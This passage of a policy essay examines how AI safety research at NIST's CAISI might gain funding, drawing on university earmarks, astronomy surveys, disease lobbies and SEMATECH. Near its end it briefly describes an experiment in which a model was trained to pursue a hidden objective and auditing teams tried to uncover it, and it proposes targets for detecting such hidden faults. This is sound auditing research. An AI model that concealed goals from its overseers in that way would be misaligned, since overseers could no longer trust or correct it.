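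A bigger difference is that AI incidents usually have a company behind them. An earthquake has no company to hold responsible, so the government's main choices afterward are to help the victims, prepare better or learn more. After the Hugging Face attack, legislators could investigate OpenAI, propose new powers over it or demand that it pay for its own safety work. These measures cost the research budget nothing and may satisfy voters more. Some of them would create a need for public research. For example, a government that wanted to use a kill switch sensibly would need people and tests to find out which models were dangerous. But unless somebody points this out while legislators are writing the bill, they may create the power without funding the research needed to use it well.

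AI safety research also lacks a target like the asteroid survey's. Astronomers can estimate how many objects of a given size exist and report what share NASA has found, and an object's orbit remains useful to know for decades. Nobody has a similar count of the ways an AI system could fail, and a test result can become outdated when a company releases its next model. Congress could still set narrower duties that outsiders could check, such as testing every leading model for specified dangers within a fixed time. CAISI could then show exactly how much of the required testing it had not done for lack of money. However, it might focus on finishing those tests even after researchers had found more important things to study.

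## Universities and professional societies as lobbies for research

Researchers are among the first to notice a cut to research funding, and many of them work for universities that employ lobbyists in Washington. A university is also often one of the largest employers in its district. But most university lobbyists mainly seek money for their own campus, so a field such as AI safety benefits only if the campus wants money for it.

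### What universities get for their lobbying

Universities learned to lobby for earmarks in the late 1970s, when Tufts University hired two lobbyists to help secure federal money for a centre on nutrition and ageing. The lobbyists turned the idea into a business, and others copied them. University earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, about a tenth of all federal funding for university research.

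*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) estimates how much earmarked funding universities gained by lobbying. Universities suit such a study unusually well because lobbyists have had to disclose what their clients spend since 1995, and an earmark names both the recipient and the amount. Universities also can't give money to candidates, so lobbying is almost the only tool they have.

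The working-paper version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002), covers 2,382 non-profit colleges and universities from 1997 to 1999. The few that lobbied spent an average of $125,726 a year and received $1.92 million in earmarks, or about $15 for every dollar spent. That ratio could easily overstate the effect of lobbying, because a university with a medical school and a well-connected president might have won its earmarks anyway.

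To deal with this, the economists controlled for the quality of each university's departments, its size, its district and its representatives in Congress. They also looked for two things that would change how much a university lobbied without directly changing its earmarks. One was its overhead rate, the extra percentage the government adds to a research grant for buildings and administration. A higher rate makes an earmark worth more to the university, and legislators are unlikely to know the rate. The other was the university's lobbying in the previous year. Congressional staff had told them that old requests don't carry over, so last year's lobbying shouldn't win this year's earmark.

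Lobbying brought in more earmark money mainly for universities whose own senator or representative sat on an Appropriations Committee. The working paper puts the average return per dollar of lobbying at $11 to $17 with a senator on the committee, $20 to $36 with a House member, and roughly zero with neither. The published version reports percentages instead. With a committee member, 10 per cent more lobbying brought 2.8 per cent more earmark money (House) or 3.5 per cent more (Senate). A press account of the same research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005), put the return on each extra dollar at more than $4.50 with a committee member and $1.56 without one. The size of the effect depends on the method, but the gap between universities with and without a committee member appears every time.

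I would trust that gap more than any of the dollar figures.

Last year's lobbying is a doubtful instrumental variable, because a university with lasting political allies would both lobby and win earmarks year after year. A cruder check is to look at four states whose representation on the Senate committee changed after the 1998 election. Earmarks rose in Arizona and Illinois, which each gained a seat, and halved in North Carolina, which lost one. But they also rose in Arkansas, which lost a seat.

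The study is also relevant to fields concentrated at elite universities, because it found that each top-ranked research department reduced a university's earmarks by about $50,000. The strongest universities probably preferred to compete for grants. Only the top 50 to 100 research universities and their associations lobbied much for the budgets of the agencies that award those grants.

### Earmarks in NIST's budget

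Congress stopped earmarking in 2011 and resumed in fiscal 2022. Members of the appropriations committees still have an advantage in securing earmarks. Citizens Against Government Waste, which campaigns against earmarks, calculated in its *2026 Congressional Pig Book* (2026) that appropriators made up 17 per cent of Congress but accounted for 38.8 per cent of earmark money in fiscal 2026. The group defines earmarks more broadly than Congress does.

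NIST's budget has become one of the places where legislators put earmarked projects. Of NIST's $1.847 billion for fiscal 2026, $663 million is earmarked, with $405.3 million in the research account and $257.9 million for construction outside NIST, according to the negotiators' statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* describes the whole $1.25 billion research account as money "to spur research advances in cutting-edge fields", although about a third of it was for earmarked projects.

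Between fiscal 2024 and 2026, earmarks in NIST's research account grew by $182.5 million, while funding for its own laboratories fell by $13.3 million. The universities' earmarks don't seem to have come out of the laboratories' funding, though. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the laboratories received $857.2 million both in 2024, when the account had $222.8 million of earmarks, and in 2025, when it had none. Legislators seem to have added much of the earmarked money because they could direct it, and might not have given it to NIST otherwise.

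The University of Maine system did especially well from the 2026 spending bill that funds NIST and several other agencies, receiving $51 million, according to Stocktonia (2026). Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, had requested $45 million of that for a health science complex. No Ivy League university received an earmark. Portland State University, which had lost a $1.9 million federal grant in 2025, got $2 million for semiconductor work and nanoscience equipment.

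AI projects can get this money too. The fiscal 2027 list published by the House Appropriations Committee includes $773,200 for a machine learning hub at Johnson C. Smith University in North Carolina. Other university projects near the top of the list would receive $772,700 each, so the money looks more evenly split than matched to each project's needs. An AI safety laboratory could pay a few researchers for a year with that amount, but it would then have to ask again. Its success would depend more on its representative in Congress than on its research.

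### Spreading grants to more states

Congress can also give more places a stake in research without choosing individual projects. In fiscal 2023, universities in California, New York, Maryland, Texas and Pennsylvania received 37.8 per cent of federal science and engineering support for higher education, according to NCSES's *Distribution of Federal Science and Engineering Support to Higher Education Institutions*. Some of this concentration reflects the five states' large populations, but it leaves many senators with little research money to defend.

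The NSF started a programme in 1979 to help states that win few of its grants. Now called the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research, or EPSCoR, it covers about half the states and several territories. It pays for equipment, staff and research projects to help their universities compete. Congress has also set targets for the NSF's wider budget. For fiscal 2026, the Senate committee proposed at least $255 million for EPSCoR and wanted 17 per cent of all NSF research funding to go to eligible states "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

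This works well in the Senate, where Wyoming has as many votes as California. In 2026 the chairs of the Senate and House Appropriations Committees, and of their subcommittees responsible for the NSF and NIST, came from eligible states: Maine, Oklahoma, Kansas and Kentucky. The senior Democrats on the same four panels came from Washington, Connecticut, Maryland and New York, none of which is eligible.

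EPSCoR has been more successful politically than in changing which states win grants. A 2013 National Academies review found that research capacity in the eligible states had improved but their combined share of federal grants had changed little. The slow progress has done the programme's supporters little political harm, because the programme would no longer be needed if the imbalance were corrected.

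### The Super Collider and the space station

In June 1993 the House saved the space station by one vote. The next day it voted by a large majority to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The Senate voted to keep both. Negotiators restored the collider's funding, but the House rejected the deal in October by 282 to 143, and Congress cancelled the project.

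| | Super Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| House vote, June 1993 | 280–150 to cancel | 216–215 to keep |
| Senate vote, September 1993 | 57–42 to keep | 59–40 to keep |
| Spent by then | About $2 billion | More than $8 billion |
| Growth in estimated cost | $4.4 billion to about $11 billion | $8 billion to about $30 billion, before a cheaper redesign |
| Location of the work | Contracts in many states, but the site and much of the money in Texas | NASA centres and large contractors in several states |
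| Foreign partners | Little money secured | Europe, Japan and Canada, with Russia joining later in 1993 |

Both the collider and the space station faced opposition from scientists, so that opposition can't explain why only the station survived. Philip Anderson, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who studied solids, told Congress that the collider would take money from more useful physics. The American Physical Society declared in 1991 that the space station lacked a scientific justification. Rising costs can't explain the difference either, since both projects had gone far over their first estimates.

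Geography probably mattered. While about two dozen states were competing to host the collider, their congressional delegations all had a reason to support it, and most of that reason disappeared when the Energy Department chose Texas in 1988. The space station already supported jobs at NASA centres and at aerospace companies around the country, which were losing defence contracts as the Cold War ended. Cancelling it would also have offended its foreign partners, and President Clinton had ordered a redesign that let wavering members of Congress say they had voted for something cheaper.

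But the station survived by one vote, so almost any of these advantages could have been decisive. The $2 billion already spent on the collider and its miles of finished tunnel didn't save it. House members who wanted to look serious about the deficit may also have found the collider an easier target after sparing the station the day before.

### How astronomers agree on what to ask for

Physicists who complained about the Superconducting Super Collider gave its opponents in Congress useful quotations. Astronomers try to settle their disagreements before lobbying Congress. About every ten years, federal agencies commission the National Academies to survey the field. Astronomers submit hundreds of short papers, panels compare the proposals and obtain cost estimates, and a committee ranks the main projects by size and type. Astronomers whose projects lose are supposed to support the list anyway,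 partly because they will want the winners' support next time.

The American Astronomical Society (2026), which has more than 8,500 members, used these rankings in an April 2026 letter to appropriators. It asked for $9 billion for NASA science and $9.9 billion for the NSF, and connected the money to named projects. These included the Roman Space Telescope, the 2010 survey's top space priority, which NASA had fully assembled under budget and ahead of schedule, and the Habitable Worlds Observatory, the latest survey's top space priority.

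A high ranking doesn't guarantee money. The NSF and the Energy Department cancelled CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the early universe that the latest survey had endorsed. In February 2026 NASA headquarters ordered a pause in work on 17 missions, many of which Congress had explicitly supported a month earlier. The society believed the missions had since received permission to resume, but couldn't tell whether they were receiving their money. As with the manufacturing centres, a well-organised field had more success with Congress than with the officials who release the money.

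AI safety researchers have a shared agenda, but they haven't ranked the topics on it. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, and the resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It was meant to identify work on which rival companies and governments could cooperate. It doesn't rank the topics or estimate their cost, so a congressional aide couldn't use it to decide whether CAISI needs $20 million or $100 million.

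AI safety researchers would need to adapt the astronomers' approach. Astronomers have to choose between projects because a telescope costs billions and can't be half built, whereas AI safety researchers can divide their money among many small projects. A ten-year plan for AI would also be out of date long before it ended. But researchers could use a survey every two years to rank the expensive resources they need to share, such as secure testing facilities and computing time, and to tell Congress what it would get at several levels of funding. The difficult part would be persuading researchers who disagree about the largest risks to defend a list that put their own work near the bottom.

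The large computing societies mostly ask for broad research budgets. In September 2024, six of them, representing more than 400,000 people, called for full funding of the research agencies in the CHIPS and Science Act (Computing Research Association, *Six Leading Computing Organizations Call on Congress*, 2024). In January 2026, seven computing organisations thanked appropriators for protecting four research budgets, including those of the NSF and NIST (CASC, *Joint Society Thank you to Appropriators*, 2026). Money for computer science may eventually reach safety researchers, but neither group asked for a dedicated budget line for them.

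### Who signs letters for NIST's AI work

Supporters of NIST's AI work have organised a letter to appropriators in each of the last three years. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published the list of organisations that signed the first, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025, 2026) published the later two letters. The table sorts the signers by type, though a few could fit in more than one row.

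| Type of signer | April 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole universities | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| University centres | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific societies | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Companies | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| Trade associations | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Campaign groups, think tanks and other non-profits | 37 | 17 | 17 |
| **Total** | **88** | **24** | **26** |

Companies account for about half of the fall in signatories since 2024. The number of universities and university centres that signed fell from ten to three. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American scientific society for AI, signed in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026. Ten organisations signed all three letters, counting the two branches of Inclusive Abundance as one, and Carnegie Mellon is the only university among them.

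A coalition of more than 140 universities, societies and businesses asked Congress for $9.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027 (Agarwal, *Science Coalition Requests Robust Funding for NSF in FY27*).

The fall in signatories may reflect how the letters were organised more than how much support the work had. Five organisations led the 2024 letter, including BSA, a software trade association whose members included many of the companies that signed. BSA signed neither of the later letters. By April 2026 the president had requested a large increase for CAISI, so potential signers may have seen less need to ask for one. That can't explain the low number in 2025, however. The 2026 count also covers only a letter to the House.

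Scientific societies also supported NIST in other ways. In a letter published by the Materials Research Society (2024), the American Chemical Society, the American Physical Society, the Computing Research Association and many quantum technology companies asked for at least $1.047 billion for NIST's research account in fiscal 2025. None of the three societies signed the AI letter a month later. Two days after the 2026 AI letter, the American Astronomical Society asked for $1.283 billion for the same account. Astronomers had a specific reason to care because NIST had closed a group whose measurements of atomic spectra they use.

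Universities were also defending their own funding. The administration had tried to withhold $584 million in research grants from the University of California and had proposed cutting the NSF's funding by 55 per cent in its 2027 budget. A university that can make only a few requests would sensibly put its own grants first.

CAISI mostly pays its own staff, so even a university that admires its work would gain little if CAISI's budget doubled, but might lose millions from a cut to the NSF. University lobbyists would have a much stronger reason to support AI safety funding if it included grants that their own researchers could apply for.

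In 2024, a long list of organisations signed a letter asking Congress to meet NIST's request for about $48 million more for AI, but Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution without the increase. Signing a letter takes an organisation almost no effort, and appropriators know it. A visit from a university president to the local representative would probably carry more weight than another dozen signatures.

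### Where the researchers work

Two of the three university signers in 2026, Carnegie Mellon and Duquesne University's ethics centre, are in Pittsburgh. The third was the University of California, Berkeley. The ten university signers in 2024 came from seven states, of which only South Carolina was eligible for EPSCoR.

The wider field is also geographically concentrated. In the United States, many AI safety researchers work around San Francisco Bay, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Berkeley, Stanford and several non-profit laboratories. Smaller groups work around Boston, New York, Pittsburgh and Washington. A reasonable guess is that most of the country's AI safety researchers work in 10 to 20 of the 435 House districts. The manufacturing programme, by contrast, has a centre in every state.

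These places also have less influence over appropriations than their wealth might suggest. In 2026, California, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had no senator on the Appropriations Committee. The main exception is Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters. One of the state's senators, Chris Van Hollen, is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes NIST's budget.

The Expanding AI Voices Act, a bipartisan House bill, could spread AI research in general more widely by directing NSF awards mainly to institutions outside the top 100 for federal research spending and to those serving minority students. Its supporters include Google, IBM, Carnegie Mellon and Morris College, a small historically Black college in South Carolina, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill seeks to boost NSF program to expand AI access*. The money could pay for new faculty, research programmes and teaching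 on responsible uses of AI. Some of the faculty might study safety, but the bill leaves that choice to the colleges and the NSF.

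## Public missions and organised patients

Medical schools lobby for research money, as other parts of universities do, but some of the most effective campaigners for medical research have wanted cures rather than grants. Research on human biology benefits nearly everyone a little, so by Olson's argument it should have few organised supporters. However, people campaigning to cure a named disease can show a particular group that they have a great deal at stake, and give them a result they can picture and ask their senator about every year. Disease charities also offer the kind of private benefits Olson described, such as advice and the company of other families in the same position.

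### Mary Lasker and the war on cancer

Mary Lasker, who built much of the American medical research lobby, was a wealthy New York businesswoman with no scientific training. Her husband, Albert, had made a fortune in advertising. When they took an interest in the country's main cancer charity, it had 1,000 members and spent nothing on research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. The Laskers and their business friends took control of the board from physicians and renamed the charity the American Cancer Society in 1944. They also got magazines and radio stations to discuss cancer at a time when many people avoided saying the word aloud. In 1948 the society raised $14 million, a quarter of it for research grants.

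In Washington, Lasker gave campaign money to sympathetic legislators in both parties and sent them statistics comparing the small cancer budget with military spending. Her most useful allies were two Democrats, John Fogarty of Rhode Island and Lister Hill of Alabama, who from 1955 chaired the House and Senate subcommittees that wrote the health budget. They held hearings where eminent doctors explained what they could do with more money, and then regularly gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, more than the president had requested. NIH's budget grew from just over $3 million to nearly $1 billion in the two decades after the war, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Biographical Overview*, while consumer prices less than doubled.

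Some of that growth would probably have come without Lasker. Penicillin had just shown what medical research could do, and few organised groups opposed such research. Lasker had also supported universal health insurance, which most doctors and business leaders fought as "socialized medicine". She concentrated on research partly because it was politically easier. Legislators who opposed the insurance plan could vote for research and tell voters they were doing something about disease.

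From the mid-1950s Lasker pressed for treatments more than for basic biology. Her close ally Sidney Farber had used an early form of chemotherapy to produce a remission of acute leukaemia in children, and in 1954 he testified before Congress and persuaded it to direct $3 million to such drugs. Three years later the National Cancer Institute, NIH's cancer research arm, was spending almost half its budget on testing chemical compounds. The testing programme's first director predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow". By the 1980s, scientists had found about thirty useful drugs.

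In December 1969, five months after the first moon landing, a committee that Lasker had founded told President Nixon in full-page newspaper advertisements that he could cure cancer. It quoted Farber, who believed that only will, money and planning were lacking. Lasker wanted a separate cancer agency that would report to the president, as NASA did. NIH's leaders and many university researchers opposed the plan, arguing that scientists working on different diseases learned from one another. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed in December 1971, was a compromise that kept the cancer institute inside NIH but let it send its budget request straight to the White House. The act also made $1.59 billion available over three years.

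Many scientists complained that Lasker was promising more than they could deliver. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer institute, compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". He was right that a cure was not close. Cancer funding barely kept up with inflation during the 1970s, and Lasker lost influence, partly because the cures hadn't come and partly because scientists had formed their own lobbying groups. The broken promises seem to have hurt her more than they hurt medical research, because NIH kept growing. Its budget passed $5 billion in 1985, according to The ASCO Post. After inflation, that was roughly 50% more than two decades earlier.

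### AIDS activists

AIDS activists wanted more money too, but they also objected to how scientists ran drug trials. Researchers often excluded volunteers who were taking other drugs, and gave placebos to some of those they accepted. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how some participants, facing a fatal illness, spoiled the results by sharing their pills with other participants or having them analysed to find out whether they contained the drug. Activists taught themselves enough about trial design to argue that researchers would get better evidence from trials whose rules patients were willing to follow.

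ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, demonstrated at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988 and on NIH's campus in 1990. Officials created a "parallel track", through which patients who couldn't join a trial could take an experimental drug before the trial ended. NIH also gave activists seats on the committees that planned its AIDS trials. Some activists later worried that early access made it harder to learn which drugs worked. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a larger trial before it approved a new AIDS drug.

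Federal spending on AIDS was already rising before ACT UP existed, so the activists were not responsible for all of the growth. But the funding has lasted. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) compared NIH's inflation-adjusted spending on 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. AIDS received $3.8 billion in 2008, a tenth of NIH's budget, and $3.0 billion in 2019. By 2019, AIDS accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the years of healthy life that Americans lost to disease and injury. That share is low partly because of treatments the research produced, which also save lives abroad, so it doesn't show that NIH overspent.

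Groups for patients with other diseases compared their research funding per death with that for AIDS and told Congress that their own disease was getting too little. These comparisons became easier after 2006, when Congress ordered NIH to classify its grants in a searchable electronic system, as *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy* recounts. NIH now publishes its spending on nearly 300 diseases and research areas, so a small charity can notice a cut without hiring a budget expert. The NSF publishes no such figure for AI safety research. If Congress required one, supporters could at least see when funding fell.

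### Alzheimer's disease

The National Alzheimer's Project Act, which President Obama signed in January 2011, required the government to write a national plan for the disease and update it every year. The law provided no research money, but the first plan, in 2012, set a goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's by 2025, and campaigners could then ask what that would cost.

A law passed in December 2014 requires NIH to estimate each year how much additional funding Alzheimer's research needs. The estimate is often called a bypass budget because the White House budget office can't cut the figure before Congress sees it. According to NIH's *Bypass Budget Proposal Archive*, the estimate goes to the president and then to Congress "without modification". The National Cancer Institute had won a similar privilege in 1971. NIH (2015) presented the first Alzheimer's estimate, for fiscal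 2017, in July 2015.

Campaigners now ask for the amount that the scientists estimate. For fiscal 2027, NIH's estimate was an additional $187.21 million, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Fiscal Year 2027 Alzheimer's Research Funding* (2026). The movement is the lobbying affiliate of the Alzheimer's Association, the largest charity in the field. The LEAD Coalition (2026) asked for that amount in an April letter signed by 475 organisations and allies. The letter sent to House appropriators about CAISI that month did not include a figure.

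The table combines figures from the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, Ballreich and colleagues, and the Alzheimer's Association's *$100 Million Increase for Alzheimer's and Dementia Research Signed into Law* (2026). The 2017 figure comes from a statement by campaigners published by MADRC, a research centre in Massachusetts.

| Fiscal year | NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias, $ million | What had changed |
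|---|---|---|
| 2011 | under 500 | Congress had just required a national plan |
| 2017 | nearly 1,400 | $400 million increase, the second large rise in a row |
| 2019 | 2,398 | Further large increases |
| 2024 | up to 3,800 | $100 million increase |
| 2026 | about 3,900 | $100 million increase, after a year on a continuing resolution |

Need alone can't explain this growth. Between 2008 and 2019, Alzheimer's and other dementias rose from 1.75 to 1.82 per cent of the country's total disease burden, while research funding for them more than quadrupled after inflation. Such a jump was rare. Across the 46 diseases, funding in 2008 explained 88 per cent of the variation in funding in 2019, and changes in disease burden explained almost none. Ballreich and colleagues suggest that researchers and officials who have built careers around a disease help to maintain its funding.

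Legislators also had a financial reason to act, since they expected an ageing population to make dementia much more expensive. Lasker used to say, "If you think research is expensive, try disease!" (the Lasker Foundation still quotes it). The Alzheimer's campaign makes the same argument and puts the cost of caring for people with dementia at $409 billion in 2026, about a hundred times the research budget. Medicare and Medicaid pay much of that cost, so a senator who cares mainly about the deficit can support the research.

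The campaign also had a champion in Senator Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the 2011 law and now chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee. In July 2025 her committee approved a $100 million increase for fiscal 2026. The House committee approved only $15 million, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances $15 Million Increase for Alzheimer's and Dementia Research* (2025). The final law had the Senate's figure, even though the president had proposed cutting NIH by about 40 per cent. Collins also had support from outside Congress, as the association says its advocates contacted legislators from all 50 states.

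Even so, the budget rose by less than 3 per cent between 2024 and 2026, which is less than inflation. The campaign also missed its 2025 goal, and the drugs approved in 2023 and 2024 only modestly slow the disease in its early stages. Congress doesn't seem to have punished the campaign for missing the goal, perhaps because more than seven million Americans still have Alzheimer's.

Patients' groups, like the manufacturing centres, have had more trouble with the executive branch than with appropriators. The LEAD Coalition's letter asked Congress to make sure that NIH spent its money fully and on time, and to limit paying several years of a grant at once, which leaves less for new grants. In October, Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) reported that Collins and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, wanted to use a spending bill to keep political appointees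 from influencing grants.

### How much money does disease lobbying bring?

Alzheimer's is a famous success, but one case can't show what lobbying usually achieves. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tracked federal research funding, advocacy, deaths and the kinds of people affected for 53 diseases each year from 1989 to 2007. Every $1,000 of lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more for the disease from NIH and the Defense Department the next year, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*.

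The money came after the lobbying, so Best's result is harder to dismiss as groups taking credit for increases they had already received. But a promising discovery could have encouraged patients to lobby and scientists to seek grants at the same time. Groups may also have lobbied hardest when they expected Congress to be generous. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how much research funding another $1,000 of lobbying would produce.

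This evidence also comes from unusually good years, because Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. A later book chapter, *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019), found that disease campaigns seldom took money from one another and did best when NIH was growing. CAISI's supporters face the opposite situation, because the 2027 House bill would cut the rest of NIST.

Best also found that lobbying led legislators to see patients, rather than scientists, as the beneficiaries of research, and so to consider which patients deserved help. Lung and liver cancer, which many people associate with smoking and drinking, received smaller funding increases than their death tolls and advocacy would predict. This disadvantage may have shrunk since. According to Ballreich and colleagues, lung cancer funding almost doubled between 2008 and 2019, while breast cancer funding fell by a quarter. But breast cancer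 still received more, although lung cancer did about three times as much harm.

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) examines how lobbying might influence research grants. The study covers 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and the 52 organisations that lobbied for research on any of them. Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself in other years, removed year-to-year changes that affected all diseases, and controlled for deaths, scientific publications and earlier grants.

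In *Can private money buy public science?*, Hegde and Sampat first tested whether lobbying led to "soft earmarks", passages of report language urging NIH to support research on a disease. Based on the coefficient in their online appendix, when lobbying for a disease doubled, Congress included about 0.17 more of these passages the next year. The true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.33.

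They then tested whether soft earmarks led to grants. More soft earmarks were associated with more grants of the kind for which NIH invites proposals on a chosen topic. For grants that scientists proposed on their own initiative, the estimated effect was less than a third as large and could easily have been zero. Lobbying had no detectable effect on grants except through soft earmarks. The total effect was between 3 and 15 per cent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*.

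This supports a causal reading better than Best's ratio does. If a breakthrough had caused both the lobbying and the grants, scientists should also have proposed more projects of their own, but grants for such projects didn't clearly rise. However, NIH may invite proposals when a field looks promising, and the gap between the two kinds of grant could be partly chance. Lobbying for most diseases changed little from year to year, so the results depend heavily on a few groups. The study is fairly good evidence that lobbying works through report language and invited proposals, but much weaker evidence for any exact sum.

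AI safety supporters could likewise seek report language directing the NSF to invite proposals on a named topic. Hegde and Sampat also found that lobbying was more likely to be associated with a change in funding when the science was advancing, so a request tied to a recent result might do better than a general appeal.

### Who could play the patients' part for AI?

People whom AI has already harmed could describe their experiences to Congress as vividly as patients do, but most of them want something other than research.

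| Group | What its members usually want | Research that might help them |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of children harmed by chatbots | Age limits, parental controls, the right to sue | Safeguards that hold up over long conversations |
| Displaced workers | Income, retraining, limits on automation | Very little |
| Fraud victims | Refunds, prosecutions, duties on banks and platforms | Detection of cloned voices and faked images |
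| People wrongly accused by automated systems | Compensation, human review | Methods for explaining a system's decisions |

Parents look like the most promising of these. In September 2025 Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, who blamed chatbots for their sons' suicides, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The following month, senators from both parties introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Part of the parents' complaint is a problem for safety research, since OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Learning why this happens and how to prevent it would help with other failures too. But an age limit could protect children sooner, and parents might reasonably think the company should pay for the research.

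Some safety research could hurt displaced workers, because an employer can replace more people with a system that makes fewer mistakes. Unions have sought contracts and laws rather than safety research. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, won limits on the use of AI after their 2023 strike.

AARP, the lobby for older Americans, could be a powerful ally for fraud victims, since it has tens of millions of members and already campaigns against scams. However, when a criminal clones a grandchild's voice, the tool is already doing what its user wants, so research on making models follow their users' intentions would not help. Better detection would help, as would models that refuse such requests.

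People wrongly accused by automated systems have a closer interest in understanding how those systems work. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud. But the victims sued for compensation and human review, neither of which required advances in computer science.

The medical model transfers poorly to AI, probably mainly because people harmed by AI can seek laws or lawsuits instead of research, while no law or lawsuit can remove a cancer patient's tumour. It transfers worst to the largest dangers, which haven't yet produced any victims. Best noticed a milder version of this problem in medicine. In a press statement quoted by Healio (2012), she said that people with pancreatic cancer often die too soon after diagnosis to tell their stories, and that their disease loses out as a result.

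Safety researchers could still work with parents on the problems they share. For example, a child-safety campaign might ask Congress to pay for independent tests of how chatbots behave after hundreds of messages. But researchers would be wrong to count those parents as supporters of research on controlling much more capable systems unless the parents say they want it.

### A technical goal as the mission

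Perhaps a goal could attract support without patients, as the moon landing did, but "solve alignment" would be a poor choice. Researchers disagree about what would count as success, few voters know what "alignment" means, and Spiegelman's objection applies because nobody yet has a theory of how to do it.

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a narrower goal, which was for researchers to be able to detect most of a model's problems by 2027 by examining its internal workings. Most people can picture an inspector finding out whether an AI system is hiding something, and scientists can measure progress, at least roughly. In an experiment Anthropic published the same year, for example, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had much less access to the model and its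 training data.

Congress could set a target for finding hidden faults like these and ask for a yearly report on the share that government testers found. The score would need careful explanation, because faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. A politician who announced after a good year that testers had "solved" deception would repeat the mistake of the cancer campaign.

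A target like this probably wouldn't bring many voters to a senator's office. The moon programme had a clear goal, but it also had large contractors and a race with the Soviet Union behind it. The asteroid survey, which had a target but no mass membership, is a more realistic model. Congress could set a target for AI safety and require CAISI to publish an unedited annual estimate of the cost of meeting it, a device that has served Alzheimer's campaigners well. An estimate from CAISI's own scientists would have given Obernolte a figure to defend when he offered his $100 million amendment, and CAISI's other supporters a sum to ask for.

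## Industry demand

A company with employees in a senator's state and lobbyists in Washington rarely has trouble getting a meeting with that senator. If AI developers and their customers pressed for public safety research, they would add much of the political leverage that CAISI's current supporters lack.

Companies don't usually lobby for public research, because they would rather own what they discover. They are more likely to want it when the work costs too much for one company, when rivals need the same result, and when nobody could keep that result private for long. They also need a commercial reason, such as customers who won't buy a product or regulators who won't allow it until the research is done. American chip makers met most of these conditions in the 1980s.

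### How chip makers won a subsidy and gave it up

In 1982, as Japanese competitors took their customers, American chip companies founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which pools its members' money to fund university research. Five years later, fourteen companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve manufacturing, and the industry asked the government to pay half the cost. According to the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003), a report by the Pentagon's science advisers did a lot to persuade the government by warning that the industry's decline might threaten national security.

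The companies together planned to pay $100 million a year for five years, and the government planned to pay the same. By the end of 1991, the companies had contributed $393.0 million and DARPA $370.3 million, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Each company generally paid between $1 million and $15 million a year, depending on how many chips it sold or bought, and each had one vote on the board.

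The work was expensive and hard to keep private. Intel told the auditors that a plant for one generation of memory chips had cost about $200 million in the late 1980s, and that one for the mid-1990s would cost $1.5 billion. SEMATECH spent more than a third of its money on outside research, mostly with the American firms that made machines for such plants, and those firms needed to sell to everyone to survive. At first, members had an exclusive right to buy the improved machines for a year. In 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right to be served first, so outsiders could get much of the benefit without paying. SEMATECH also charged late joiners for the years they had missed, to discourage companies from waiting to see whether it succeeded.

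Some of the companies that paid for the shared research were dissatisfied. Six companies told GAO that they were at least breaking even, but Harris and LSI Logic had received less than they expected. They had wanted better production methods, but SEMATECH had turned to helping equipment makers. The think tank CSIS recounts in *Implementing the CHIPS Act* that SEMATECH put $75 million into one equipment maker, GCA, which closed anyway.

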